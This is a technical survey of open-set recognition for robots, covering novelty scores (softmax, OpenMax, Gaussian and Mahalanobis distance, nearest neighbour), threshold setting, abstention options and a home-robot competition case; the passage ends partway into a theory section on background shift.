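# Open-set recognition and abstention in robots under distribution shift

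## Known and novel inputs, and what a robot can do about them

Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to 2013, when Scheirer and colleagues described how almost every vision model of the time was built on the assumption that the classes encountered in use would be exactly those in the training data. Robots rely on such models, and a robot in a house or on a road will encounter kinds of objects that were not in its training data.

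A home robot that clears tables has been trained on pictures of mugs and bowls in bright kitchens. One evening, the table holds a squat, cylindrical ceramic candle holder with a finger loop, next to an ordinary mug in dim light. The training pictures included no candle holders, so this one is a novel input, meaning an input from a class, object or task that was not in the training data. The mug belongs to a known class and only looks different from before. A person would not confuse the two situations, but a robot has difficulty telling them apart, in large part because both objects produce images unlike the training images.

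### An answer for "none of these"

An ordinary classifier has no way to turn the candle holder down. For each class $c$ the network computes a raw score, the logit $l_c$, and a last step called softmax converts the logits into shares that add up to one:

$$S_c(x) = \frac{e^{l_c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{l_{c'}(x)}}$$

Suppose a mug in good light gets a logit of 2.0 for "mug" and 0.5 for "bowl". Softmax gives 82% mug and 18% bowl. If a candle holder gets −3.0 and −4.5, weak evidence for either class, softmax still gives 82% and 18%, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, point out that softmax by construction cannot return "none of the known classes". They trained a network on handwritten digits and then fed it characters from the Devanagari script, most of which got a high score for some digit. Bendale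 and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, show a photograph of rocks that a network labelled as a baseball.

The obvious repair is to add a class called "other" and fill it with examples. Bendale and Boult object that nobody can collect examples of everything else in the world. Dhamija and colleagues turn the objection into definitions:

- Known classes are the ones the network should identify: mugs and bowls. There are finitely many.
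- Known-unknown classes are ones the network should reject and for which the builders do have examples, such as plates and vases.
- Unknown-unknown classes are all the rest, with no example in training. The candle holder sits here, and the supply is infinite.

When Dhamija and colleagues trained their digit network with handwritten letters as known unknowns, most of the Devanagari characters moved into the region for rejected inputs, but many still landed among the digits. An "other" class therefore helps, but it still misses an unpredictable share of novel inputs. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey, adds the category of unknown-known classes, which have a description in the training data but no images.

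Open-set recognition puts a test in front of the label. The system computes a novelty score, a number that rises as an input looks less like the training data, and compares it with a threshold, the score above which it rejects the input as novel. Meyer and Drummond (2019), in *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*, write the rule with $n(x)$ for the novelty score and $\delta$ for the threshold:

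$$\text{label}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the most probable known class} & \text{if } n(x) \le \delta \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } n(x) > \delta \end{cases}$$

The score may come from a distance, a likelihood or something else. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) stresses that the system must still label known things correctly while it detects unknown ones. A robot that rejected every object on the table would catch every unknown one, such as a candle holder, but it could not clear the table.

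If the dim mug scores above the threshold, the robot rejects it, which is a false alarm. If the candle holder scores below the threshold, the robot treats it as a mug, which is a missed novelty. Meyer and Drummond call the result a silent failure because the system gives no sign that anything is wrong. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed novelties.

Researchers usually report the ROC-AUC to compare scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores above a randomly chosen known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Meyer and Drummond used the distance to the nearest training example as the score and reached 0.90 for car models the network had never seen and 0.80 for unseen bird species.

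Those numbers can make a detector look better than it is when novelty is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 objects are novel, and a threshold catches 90 of them while rejecting only 5% of the known objects. It also raises 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which a score meant to warn of a robot's failures reached a ROC-AUC of 0.972 but still produced frequent false warnings.

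Miller and colleagues think that vision-language models still face the open-set problem, even though they are trained on internet-scale data. Such a model compares an image with a list of text labels and returns the closest one, so the list, rather than the training set, now limits what it can recognize. If the list contains only "mug" and "bowl", the model labels a candle holder as one of the two, however many candle holders were in its training data.

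The researchers ran six such classifiers on 50,000 images, once with the correct label on the list and once without it. With the threshold set to keep 95% of the correct answers, about half of the accepted answers were for images whose label was missing. This share would be lower in a kitchen with few unfamiliar objects, because the test contains more images with missing labels than correct answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the reasoning about lists applies to any model used this way. Simply making the list longer caused the models to misclassify more often.

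### New classes and background shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a dataset for testing novelty detectors, uses the term "semantic shift" when new data has labels that were absent from training, as with the candle holder. It uses "covariate shift" when the images change but their correct labels stay the same, as with the dim mug.

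Background shift, a term taken from *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025), is used here for the part of a distribution shift that changes how known classes look or how often they occur, apart from any new class. Dim lighting changes how objects look, and a home with eleven bowls and one mug changes how often each class occurs. The paper uses the term more narrowly, requiring that the known things in the new setting overlap with the range of those in the old one. Out-of-distribution (OOD) is a looser term for any input unlike the training data, whichever part of the shift is responsible.

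A robot should respond in opposite ways to a known object whose appearance has changed and to an object of a new class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, holds that a network should still classify a blurry picture of a dog as a dog. Likewise, the robot should pick up the dimly lit mug but be wary of the unfamiliar candle holder. Novelty scores do not reliably separate the two cases. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading methods of its day relied so heavily on changes in appearance that they easily mistook altered examples of known classes for new classes.

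Unlike most new classes, background shift also comes in degrees, so there is no natural point at which an image becomes out-of-distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test images step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is unclear whether the images at the 80% step should count as out-of-distribution, since the classifier still gets most of them right.

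Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, treat new object classes and changed conditions, such as lighting, as separate axes and point out that common benchmarks vary both together. Robots also encounter both together. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, observe that clothes, pots and pans vary between households and countries, so every home differs from the laboratory where the engineers trained the robot. A home with an unfamiliar candle holder may also have a dim lamp. If the novelty score rises there, the score alone doesn't show whether the object or the lighting raised it.

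### What changes when the output moves something

*The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) is the classic statement of why robots need open-set recognition. In its simplified account, computer vision turns images into information, while robotic vision turns them into actions. A robot in an uncontrolled environment will inevitably meet classes, textures and conditions that its training data did not cover. If its vision system then wrongly reports a known object with high confidence, the robot acts on the error, and the consequences can be catastrophic.

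The position paper arranges the learning problems in levels. The lowest is the closed-set assumption, where the paper places the best object detectors of its time. The next two are confidence scores that behave like real probabilities and then the ability to identify unknowns. The higher levels are learning from new examples of known classes, learning new classes, and choosing which examples to ask a person about. The paper has no experiment of its own, and the detectors it discusses are long out of date, but its argument does not depend on them.

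A robot's camera delivers a stream of images in which neighbouring images are nearly identical. The robot can gather evidence over time, but its errors also come in runs. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a car that trained on shuffled images from all weathers and then drives a whole trip in a single kind of weather. If the lamp causes an error in one of the home robot's images, it will probably do so in the next hundred, and a hundred agreeing labels are then worth little more than one. Setting a threshold is also harder for a stream. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would interrupt the robot about every ten seconds if the errors were independent.

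A robot's own behaviour also affects what it sees next. Sinha and colleagues imagine a delivery drone whose builders fly it slowly and cautiously to collect data on how other aircraft and people respond. When the drone later flies aggressively, the others respond differently, and the learned model makes errors because the drone itself has caused a shift. But a robot can also use its movement to see better. Sünderhauf and colleagues suggest that it could move its camera or push aside whatever blocks its view.

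A robot has to act even after it labels an input "unknown". Sinha and colleagues note that it must always choose some action, including when a monitor indicates that the learned component is unreliable on the current input. If an arm is holding a full mug when the monitor raises an alarm, it can hold on, lower the mug or let go, and even doing nothing has consequences.

What the alarm can do is keep the policy, the learned rule that turns the robot's observations into actions, from having its way. Abstention means declining to carry out the policy's action, and it takes several forms:

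- Stopping, or never starting. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a home robot could leave unfamiliar objects alone and so avoid dropping them.
- Slowing down, which leaves time for more images and makes a collision milder.
- Asking a person. Meyer and Drummond have the robot request a label for objects that lie far from anything in training and close to many other unlabelled ones, since a lone oddity teaches it little.
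- Switching to a fallback, a different behaviour kept ready for the purpose. A drone might land, or fly on in some reduced mode.

All of these responses have drawbacks, and some create new dangers. For example, the drone's fallback must not land it on a busy road. A robot also doesn't need to respond to every novel input. Sinha and colleagues point out that failing to detect an unfamiliar bird far away is less likely to end in a collision than missing a nearby tree.

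### Unfamiliar and unsuccessful

The home robot's action can succeed or fail whether the input is familiar or novel.

| | The action succeeds | The action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The robot lifts a mug in good light | The robot drops a mug in good light |
| Unfamiliar input | The robot lifts the candle holder by its loop | The robot tips the candle holder and spills the wax |

A novelty score can help with the spilled wax, but not with the mug dropped in good light, because nothing about that mug looked new. If the robot would have lifted the candle holder safely, stopping it wastes a good action. "False alarm" has two meanings here. For a novelty detector, it means flagging a known input as novel, and for a failure monitor, it means flagging an episode as failing when it would have succeeded. An alarm over the candle holder is false only in the second sense, because the object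 is novel but the robot would have lifted it safely.

Guérin and colleagues drew the same distinction for image classifiers, and argued for grading monitors on the errors they catch rather than the novelty they detect. They noted an exception for new classes, since a classifier can never be right about a class it has no name for. This exception does not carry over to robots, because a robot that mistakes a candle holder for a mug may well still lift it.

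In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) counted failures under background shift. They ran OpenVLA, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, on simulated table-top tasks. They changed the starting conditions in seven ways, including the camera position, the lighting, the wording of the instruction and the layout of the objects. None of the changes introduced a new class of object. Of 1,400 attempts under changed conditions, 649 failed. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for changed layouts to 77.5% for a moved camera, so every type of change produced both successes and failures.

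Zhu and colleagues also trained a detector that checked each starting image and instruction before the arm moved. It flagged 1,184 of the 1,400 starts. By subtraction, 604 of those attempts failed and 580 succeeded, so a robot that refused every flagged start would have lost nearly one successful run for each failure it avoided. It would still have made 45 failed attempts. The detector was also trained on examples of the same seven disturbances, an advantage that a robot in an unforeseen kitchen would not have. They report no success rate for undisturbed starts, so their counts fill in only the bottom row of the table.

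## How likelihoods, distances and clusters pick out novel inputs

Researchers can compute a novelty score from a trained network's logits or from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents an input inside the network. Images of the same class tend to have similar embeddings, so they form a cluster. Researchers hope that an object of an unfamiliar class will fall outside all the clusters, and most novelty scores test for this in some way.

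Real embeddings can have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the scores work. Suppose a network places every object on the table at a point $(z_1, z_2)$. Mugs centre on (0, 0) and bowls on (6, 0), and each cluster is a round bell shape with a spread (standard deviation) of 1 in every direction. The share of a cluster that lies within distance $r$ of its centre is $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$, which reaches 95% at $r = 2.45$. The robot can therefore reject any object more than 2.45 from both centres and still keep 95% of the mugs and 95% of the bowls. Three novel objects then turn up:

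| Position of the novel object | Distance to mugs | Distance to bowls | Highest softmax probability | Outcome with a cut-off of 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50%, a tie | Rejected |
| (1, 1.5) | 1.8 | 5.2 | 99.9994% mug | Wrongly accepted as a mug |
| (−10, 0) | 10.0 | 16.0 | Over 99.9999% mug | Rejected |

The cut-off misses the object at (1, 1.5) because the network has placed it among the mugs. Softmax probability misses both that object and the one at (−10, 0), which is far from any mug.

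### Confidence far from the training data

The simplest novelty score uses only the classifier's ordinary output. It takes the highest softmax share and subtracts it from one:

$$n(x) = 1 - \max_c S_c(x)$$

In the example, the best possible classifier gives "mug" a logit that exceeds the logit for "bowl" by half the difference between the two squared distances, or $18 - 6z_1$. At (3, 4) the gap is zero, so the classifier is split evenly and the score is high. A mug at the centre of its cluster has a gap of 18. The object at (−10, 0) has a gap of 78, so it gets a higher confidence than the mug at the centre. The formula doesn't include the vertical coordinate, so an object at (0, 100) would get the same confidence as the mug at the centre.

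The score catches the object at (3, 4) only because it lies on the border between the two classes. Bendale and Boult describe this as rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, and they found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce uncertain predictions. Their clearest counterexamples are "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but a network labels with near certainty. Softmax depends on differences between logits, so such an image can reach high confidence partly by lowering the logits of the other classes.

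The underlying fault has a formal name, open space risk. In their version of the definition, which they adapted from Scheirer and colleagues, Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, define open space $\mathcal{O}$ as everything farther than some radius $r$ from every known training example. They then draw a large ball $S_o$ that contains the training examples and the open space around them. If $f_y$ is the function by which the system recognises class $y$, the risk is

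$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f_y(z)\,dz}{\int_{S_o} f_y(z)\,dz}$$

Open space risk is the share of the area labelled "mug" that lies far from any training example. Take a ball of radius 20 around (3, 0), let $f_y$ be 1 wherever the system answers "mug" and 0 elsewhere, and assume that the training mugs cover the disc of radius 2.45. Softmax without a threshold labels half the ball as mug, an area of 628. The disc has an area of 19, so the open space risk is 97%, and it approaches 100% as the ball grows. With the distance cut-off, the robot answers "mug" only inside the disc, so the risk is zero.

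A system could lower open space risk by rejecting nearly everything, so Bendale and Boult minimise the sum of that risk and ordinary error on the training data. They prove that a system can reach zero open space risk by thresholding a score that falls with distance from known examples, but warn that at this threshold it may barely generalise to new examples of known classes.

Open space risk also measures regions of the embedding rather than objects in the world. The object at (1, 1.5) lies close to training examples, so accepting it adds nothing to the risk even though the answer is wrong. Zero open space risk guarantees only that the robot rejects inputs that are far from the training examples in the embedding.

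### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult proposed as a replacement for softmax, adds an output for "unknown" and ties it to distance. It treats the full list of logits as a point in space. The reasoning is that a picture of a great white shark also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, while leaving those for birds and baseballs low. A fooling image may push up the logit for the shark, but it rarely reproduces the rest of the pattern. The method works as follows:

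1. For each known class $j$, average the logit lists of the training images that the network classified correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector, $\mu_j$.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to $\mu_j$, keep the 20 largest distances, and fit a Weibull distribution to them. Statisticians use this curve to model extreme values. It gives $F_j(d)$, the estimated probability that an input at distance $d$ is an outlier for class $j$.
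3. For a new image, take the $\alpha = 10$ classes with the highest logits and shrink each one. The class ranked $i$ changes from $v_j$ to

$$\hat{v}_j = v_j\left(1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}F_j(d_j)\right)$$

4. Add up everything removed in this way and use the total as the logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the known classes and "unknown" together. Reject the image if "unknown" comes out highest, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

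The version above follows the OpenMax paper's verbal description. The paper's printed equation reverses the Weibull term, which would shrink the logits of typical images the most.

If the top class has a logit of 10 and $F_j$ is 0.8, 72% of that logit moves to "unknown", leaving the class with 2.8 and "unknown" with 7.2. Ignoring the other classes, softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of about 99%.

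Using only the largest distances makes sense because the decision concerns the edge of the cluster, and the points in its dense middle are little help in locating that edge. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more novel images but also too many known ones. OpenMax correctly handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 test images than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about 4%.

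Bendale and Boult acknowledge that the method misses some novel inputs. An unfamiliar species of shark produces nearly the same pattern as a familiar one, so its distance stays small, like that of the object at (1, 1.5). They kept the threshold on the winning probability partly to catch such cases, since the logits may still be low overall.

OpenMax also raises false alarms over images that contain several objects. One image labeled "agama", a kind of lizard, also showed a jeep, and OpenMax rejected the agama label. It accepted the lizard in one crop of the image and the jeep in another. Cropping images first might therefore help a robot that is looking at a crowded table.

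### Likelihood under a density model

OpenMax measures how far an input is from a cluster's centre but ignores the cluster's shape. A density model also describes the shape by assigning each point a likelihood $p(z)$, which is high where training examples are dense. The novelty score is usually $-\log p(z)$.

Mao, Yao and Luo (2018), in *Distribution Networks for Open Set Learning*, fit one Gaussian, or bell-shaped cluster, to each class:

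$$p_k(z) = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right)}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^D\,|\Sigma_k|}}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of class $k$ and $D$ is the number of dimensions. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ describes how widely the class spreads in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Its determinant $|\Sigma_k|$ grows with the volume of the cluster. Mao and colleagues train the network so that each training image becomes likely under the Gaussian of its own class. The method labels an input novel if its likelihood falls below the threshold of every class. Otherwise, it assigns the input to the most likely class among those whose thresholds it meets.

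Each class needs its own threshold because a wide cluster has a low density everywhere. Suppose the bowls had a spread of 3 instead of 1. Their cluster would cover nine times the area, so the density at its center would be a ninth of the density at the center of the mug cluster. A single likelihood threshold that keeps 95% of the mugs would then keep only 55% of the bowls.

In high dimensions, an input can get a high likelihood without resembling any training example. Embeddings with 512 dimensions are fairly common, and *Applying Center Loss to Multidimensional Feature Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Kanaoka, Tanaka and Tamukoh, 2022) uses one of that size. If all 512 coordinates varied independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 90% of a class would lie between 21.5 and 23.8 from its centre. Almost none of it would lie near the centre, where the density is highest.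 An input at the centre would therefore get the highest possible likelihood, and no likelihood threshold could reject it.

A density model also depends on the shape it assumes for the data's distribution. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the classes follow distributions from different families.

A well-fitted Gaussian can still give a poor score if the score is computed badly from it. *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020) uses a box centred on the class, with the input at one corner. The method takes one minus the probability inside the box as the chance that the input belongs to the class. For the object at (3, 4), the box contains 99.7% of the mugs, so the chance is 0.3% and the method would reject the object. For the object at (−10, 0), the box is 20 wide but has no height, so it contains no mugs and the method gives the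 object a 100% chance of being a mug.

In higher dimensions, a point that is extreme in one coordinate and ordinary in the rest can go undetected in the same way. The method also reconstructs the input from the embedding and rejects it if the reconstruction is poor, which may catch some of these points.

### Mahalanobis distance and mixtures

The exponent in the Gaussian formula contains a distance that is useful by itself. The Mahalanobis distance from a class is

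$$d_k(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the cluster's centre, in units of the cluster's spread in that direction. If the mugs had a spread of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, an object at (3, 0) would be at distance 1 and an object at (0, 3) would be at distance 3, even though their straight-line distances from the centre are equal. The formula also leaves out the determinant of the covariance matrix, so the same cut-off keeps the same share of a wide cluster as of a narrow one, which avoids the problem with the bowls.

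*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which identifies drones by their radio signals, computes this distance to every known class and keeps the smallest. In *Open Set Recognition Using the Feature Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Kanaoka, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2021) let the classifier pick a class and measure the distance to that class only. The two methods can give different results when the classifier's pick is not the nearest class. If the classifier labels an object in the middle of the bowl cluster as a mug, the drone method would label it a bowl, while Kanaoka and colleagues' method would label it unknown.

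Estimating the covariance matrix takes many training examples. In 512 dimensions it has 131,328 distinct entries per class, and with fewer than 513 examples it has no inverse, which the distance formula requires. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025), which applies the same distance to gas sensors, adds a regularisation term to the matrix for this reason. Mao and colleagues tried several simplified matrices and found that giving each class a separate variance for every coordinate worked worse than simpler versions, some of which used one matrix for all classes.

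One Gaussian per class also fails when a class has several typical appearances. Suppose mugs seen from the side are centred on (0, 0) and mugs seen from above on (0, 8), both with a spread of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them is centred on (0, 4), where there are no mugs, so a novel object at that point gets a distance of zero.

A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) allows several bell shapes:

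$$p(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_m\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_m,\Sigma_m)$$

The weight $\pi_m$ is the share of the data that belongs to component $m$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. The novelty score can be the negative log-likelihood of $z$ under the whole mixture or the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component, $\min_m d_m(z)$. With one component for each view of the mug, the object at (0, 4) is at a distance of 4 from both components, so the robot rejects it.

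The designer has to choose the number of components $M$. With too few, the accepted region includes areas with no training data, and with too many, components fit individual training images. Bendale and Boult considered using several means per class in OpenMax but used only one, arguing that the pattern of related logits should change little with viewpoint. They left the use of several means for later work.

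### Distance to the nearest training example

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape. It is the distance to the closest training example:

$$n(z) = \min_i \lVert z - z_i \rVert$$

With a cut-off of $r$, this rule rejects exactly the region that Bendale and Boult define as open space. The accepted region can follow any curve or gap in the data.

Nearest-example distance is also sensitive to mistakes in the data. If someone has put a photograph of a vase among the mug pictures, and its embedding lies at (−10, 0), the robot will accept similar vases as mugs. Using the distance to the fifth-nearest example prevents this, because one stray picture is no longer enough for the robot to accept an object. But the robot will then treat every object from a known class with only three or four training pictures as novel.

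The nearest-neighbour score also requires the robot to store an embedding for each training image and search through them, whereas a Gaussian needs only a centre and a covariance matrix for each class. It does no better than the other scores on the object at (1, 1.5), which has mugs on all sides. If the network gives two different objects the same embedding, no score computed from that embedding can separate them.

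### Where the cut-off comes from

All of these scores need a threshold, and the usual way to set one requires only known objects. The builders set aside some images of mugs and bowls that the network did not train on, compute each image's novelty score and sort the scores. If they set aside 200 images and use the 190th lowest score, the 95th percentile, as the threshold, about 5% of known objects will cause a false alarm. Conformal prediction adds a formal guarantee to this procedure, provided that later inputs resemble the ones set aside.

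*A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on validation data. Kanaoka and colleagues instead use the distance that should enclose 95% of the fitted Gaussian, which is accurate only if the class is actually Gaussian.

*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* sets the cut-off at the average distance within a class plus three standard deviations, assuming that the distances roughly follow a normal distribution. In the two-dimensional example, this cut-off is 3.2. The share of known objects beyond it is 0.56%, rather than the 0.13% expected under a normal distribution, because distances cannot fall below zero and have a longer upper tail.

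Using the training images themselves to set the threshold is a more serious mistake. Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Deep Open World Recognition by Clustering*, tested this with a dataset of household objects, where 26 classes were known and 25 unknown. The test images of known classes showed different individual objects from those in training, much as a new home has different mugs. They compared four ways of setting the threshold on top of the same embedding:

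| How the threshold was set | Known objects rejected | Unknown objects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| By a rule of thumb during training, one for all classes | 84.4% | 98.8% |
| Learned during training, one per class | 83.0% | 98.6% |
| Learned on held-out images, one for all classes | 4.4% | 26.9% |
| Learned on held-out images, one per class | 27.4% | 65.2% |

The first column of percentages covers only objects that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly. A network fits its training images more tightly than new ones, so a threshold set on the training images is too strict and rejects most new mugs. Setting the threshold on held-out images largely fixes this. However, even the best of the four methods rejected more than a quarter of the objects it should have accepted and accepted about a third of the novel ones.

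A percentile of known data sets only the false-alarm rate. How many novel objects the robot will miss depends on where those objects land. If candle holders formed a cluster around (3, 4) with a spread of 1, the cut-off of 2.45 would accept fewer than one in a hundred of them. If the same cluster lay around (1, 1.5), the cut-off would accept about two thirds. The mugs and bowls are identical in both cases, so no amount of data about them can show which case the robot is in.

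Builders can try to get around this by testing with some novel classes of their own. Mao and colleagues trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 6 and set their thresholds using 7 as a stand-in for unknown classes, then tested on 8 and 9 as well. Bendale and Boult also included a sample of unknown images when they adjusted OpenMax, but they intended only a rough calibration, since stand-ins, like the examples in an "other" class, cannot cover everything unknown. If the lighting changes, even the false-alarm rate may no longer be 5%.

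### Making the known classes compact

If the embedding determines what a score can detect, one remedy is to train a better embedding. "Clustering" here means adding a term to the training loss that pulls images of the same class together in the embedding.

Centre loss is the simplest version. Kanaoka and colleagues keep a centre $c_k$ for every class and add to the usual classification loss the squared distance of each training image from its own centre:

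$$L_c = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert z_i - c_{y_i}\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the class of image $i$. In their 2021 paper, which had no such term, they had blamed a weak result on photographs of objects on the variety within each class. With centre loss, the score on those photographs rose from 0.610 to 0.715. The score was macro-F1, an average over classes that balances missed objects against wrong labels. The two numbers come from separate papers, so other changes in the training may account for part of the gain.

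Fontanel and colleagues use two clustering losses. The global loss converts an image's distances to all class centres into probabilities and trains the network to give the image's own centre the largest one, so that the image lies closer to that centre than to the others. The local loss compares images processed together in one training step. It is low when an image's close neighbours belong to the same class and high when images of other classes are mixed in. The two losses performed about equally well alone and better together.

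They then learn a radius for each class from images that the network has not trained on. The loss increases when an image of the class falls outside the radius or an image of another class falls inside it. The radius settles where these two kinds of error balance. The researchers randomly vary the brightness, hue and saturation of the images so that the radius allows for some change in appearance.

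More compact clusters could prevent the error in this example. If training reduced the spread of the mugs from 1 to 0.5, the cut-off that keeps 95% of them would fall from 2.45 to 1.22. The object at (1, 1.5) is 1.8 from the centre, so the robot would reject it.

Compact clusters help pick out a novel object only if training doesn't also move that object's features toward a known class. The clustering losses involve only known classes, so nothing in them stops the network from pulling a mug-like candle holder toward the mug cluster. Mao and colleagues, whose training also makes classes compact, saw this kind of overlap in their tests on photographs, where unfamiliar horses mixed with known deer and unfamiliar trucks with known cars. Compact clusters therefore offer the least assurance for objects that resemble a known class, which are the ones a robot is most likely to confuse.

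### From rejected inputs to new classes

Clustering can also group inputs the robot has already rejected, so that repeated sightings of the same unknown object are linked. A home robot that encounters the same candle holder every evening should eventually stop treating it as novel.

Bendale and Boult named this problem open-world recognition. In their definition, a solution needs an open-set recogniser that marks inputs as unknown, a labelling process that turns the unknowns into examples of new classes, and a learning step that adds those classes to the recogniser. They would like all three steps to be automatic but assume people supply the labels.

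The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm represents each class $k$ by its mean $\mu_k$. Up to a constant factor, it scores the class as $1 - d(z,\mu_k)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the cut-off, and rejects an input whose score is zero or less for every class. Adding a class requires little more than computing another mean.

Fontanel and colleagues criticise this algorithm for learning its embedding from the first set of classes and never updating it. But retraining the network on new classes moves the embeddings of the old ones, and the network starts to forget them. To counter this, they store 2,000 old images, mix them into the later training and penalise the network for changing its embeddings.

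The drone paper pools the rejected inputs and clusters them into candidate classes, so that a person could label a whole group at once.

Mao and colleagues object that inputs arrive one at a time, so a system cannot wait for the rest. Their system creates a new class from the first rejected input. It centres the class on that input and sets the class's spread and threshold to the averages across the stand-in novel classes. Suppose the object at (3, 4) starts a class with a spread of 1 and a threshold of 2.45. If another object then lands at (3.5, 5), it is 1.1 from the centre, which is within the threshold, so it joins the class and the centre moves to (3.25, 4.5).

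The outcome depends on which object comes first, so Mao and colleagues averaged ten runs. Telling novel classes apart was harder than detecting them. In their best setting for handwritten digits, the F1 score was 0.937 for recognising that a digit was novel but averaged 0.707 when the system also had to keep the novel digits separate.

A group of rejected inputs may not be a new class. In dim light, familiar mugs could fall past the cut-off and form a tight cluster.

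### Per-class Gaussians on a home robot

In the RoboCup@Home competition, robots carry out household tasks. The organisers show the teams a set of objects during the setup days just before the contest, but the robots also encounter objects the teams have never seen. Shiba, Ono and colleagues (2022) write in *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2022 Team Description Paper* that only a few teams had tried to recognise these unseen objects as unknown. Their team, from the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan, did so with the method of Kanaoka and colleagues at the same institute.

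The team used a Toyota Human Support Robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. After training a classifier on the known objects, they fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of each class, which took only one more pass through the training data. During a task, the robot crops the image around an object, and the classifier proposes a label. The robot then computes the Mahalanobis distance from the object's embedding to the Gaussian for that label. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the robot changes the label to "unknown".

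The team ran the system at the World Robot Summit 2020 and won first prize in its category. Shiba and colleagues report that the robot recognised "some of the unknown objects as unknown", but they do not say how many it caught or missed, or how many known objects it wrongly rejected. The prize covers the whole robot, including its speed and grasping, so it is weak evidence about the novelty detector. The entry does show that per-class Gaussians can run on a working robot in a competition.

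Fumoto, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) describe the team's more recent system in *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper*. It uses a trained detector for known objects and a model called Grounding DINO for unknown ones. Grounding DINO finds whatever matches a written description, such as a colour, material or category. A second model then outlines the object so that the robot can grasp it. The paper describes no per-class Gaussians or novelty threshold.

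This lets the robot pick up a candle holder without having trained on one, which the older system could not do. But a person, or the language model that plans the robot's tasks, must first specify a candle holder as the target. Finding an object that matches a description is a different task from detecting one that fits no known class, and mistaking the candle holder for a mug would not trigger a search for a candle holder.

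## Theory: when novelty can be told from change in known things

Suppose the robot measures a single feature of each object. For mugs in the training data, the feature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The novelty score is the distance from 0, and the robot rejects any object that scores above 1.96, so 5% of mugs cause a false alarm. In a home with a dim lamp, the feature drifts upwards by two standard deviations for every mug. If $Z$ is a standard normal variable, the share of mugs that the robot rejects becomes

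$$P(|Z + 2| > 1.96) = P(Z > -0.04) + P(Z < -3.96) \approx 52\%$$

The score still measures unfamiliarity correctly, since these mugs do look less like the training mugs, but it does not show whether a known object has changed or the object is of a new kind. Candle holders centred on 2, with a spread of 1, would produce the same scores in a home where the mugs had not drifted, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

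If the builders knew about the drift, they could raise the threshold to 3.64 to bring false alarms back to 5%. But the robot would then miss 36% of novel objects centred on 4, up from 2%.

A robot that looks at many objects together has more evidence for telling drifted mugs from new objects than one that looks at each object alone. A rejection rate of 52% could come from drifted mugs, or from a home where no mug has drifted and 49% of the objects are candle holders far from the mugs. The measurements would form two separate humps in the home with candle holders, but only one if the mugs had drifted.

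### Two homes with identical data

In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria ask when such a collection is enough. The learner receives labelled training data from a distribution $P_S$, which covers $k$ known classes, and an unlabelled collection from the new setting, called the target. The target is a mixture:

$$P_T(x, y) = (1 - \alpha)\,P_{T,[k]}(x, y) + \alpha\,P_{T,k+1}(x)$$

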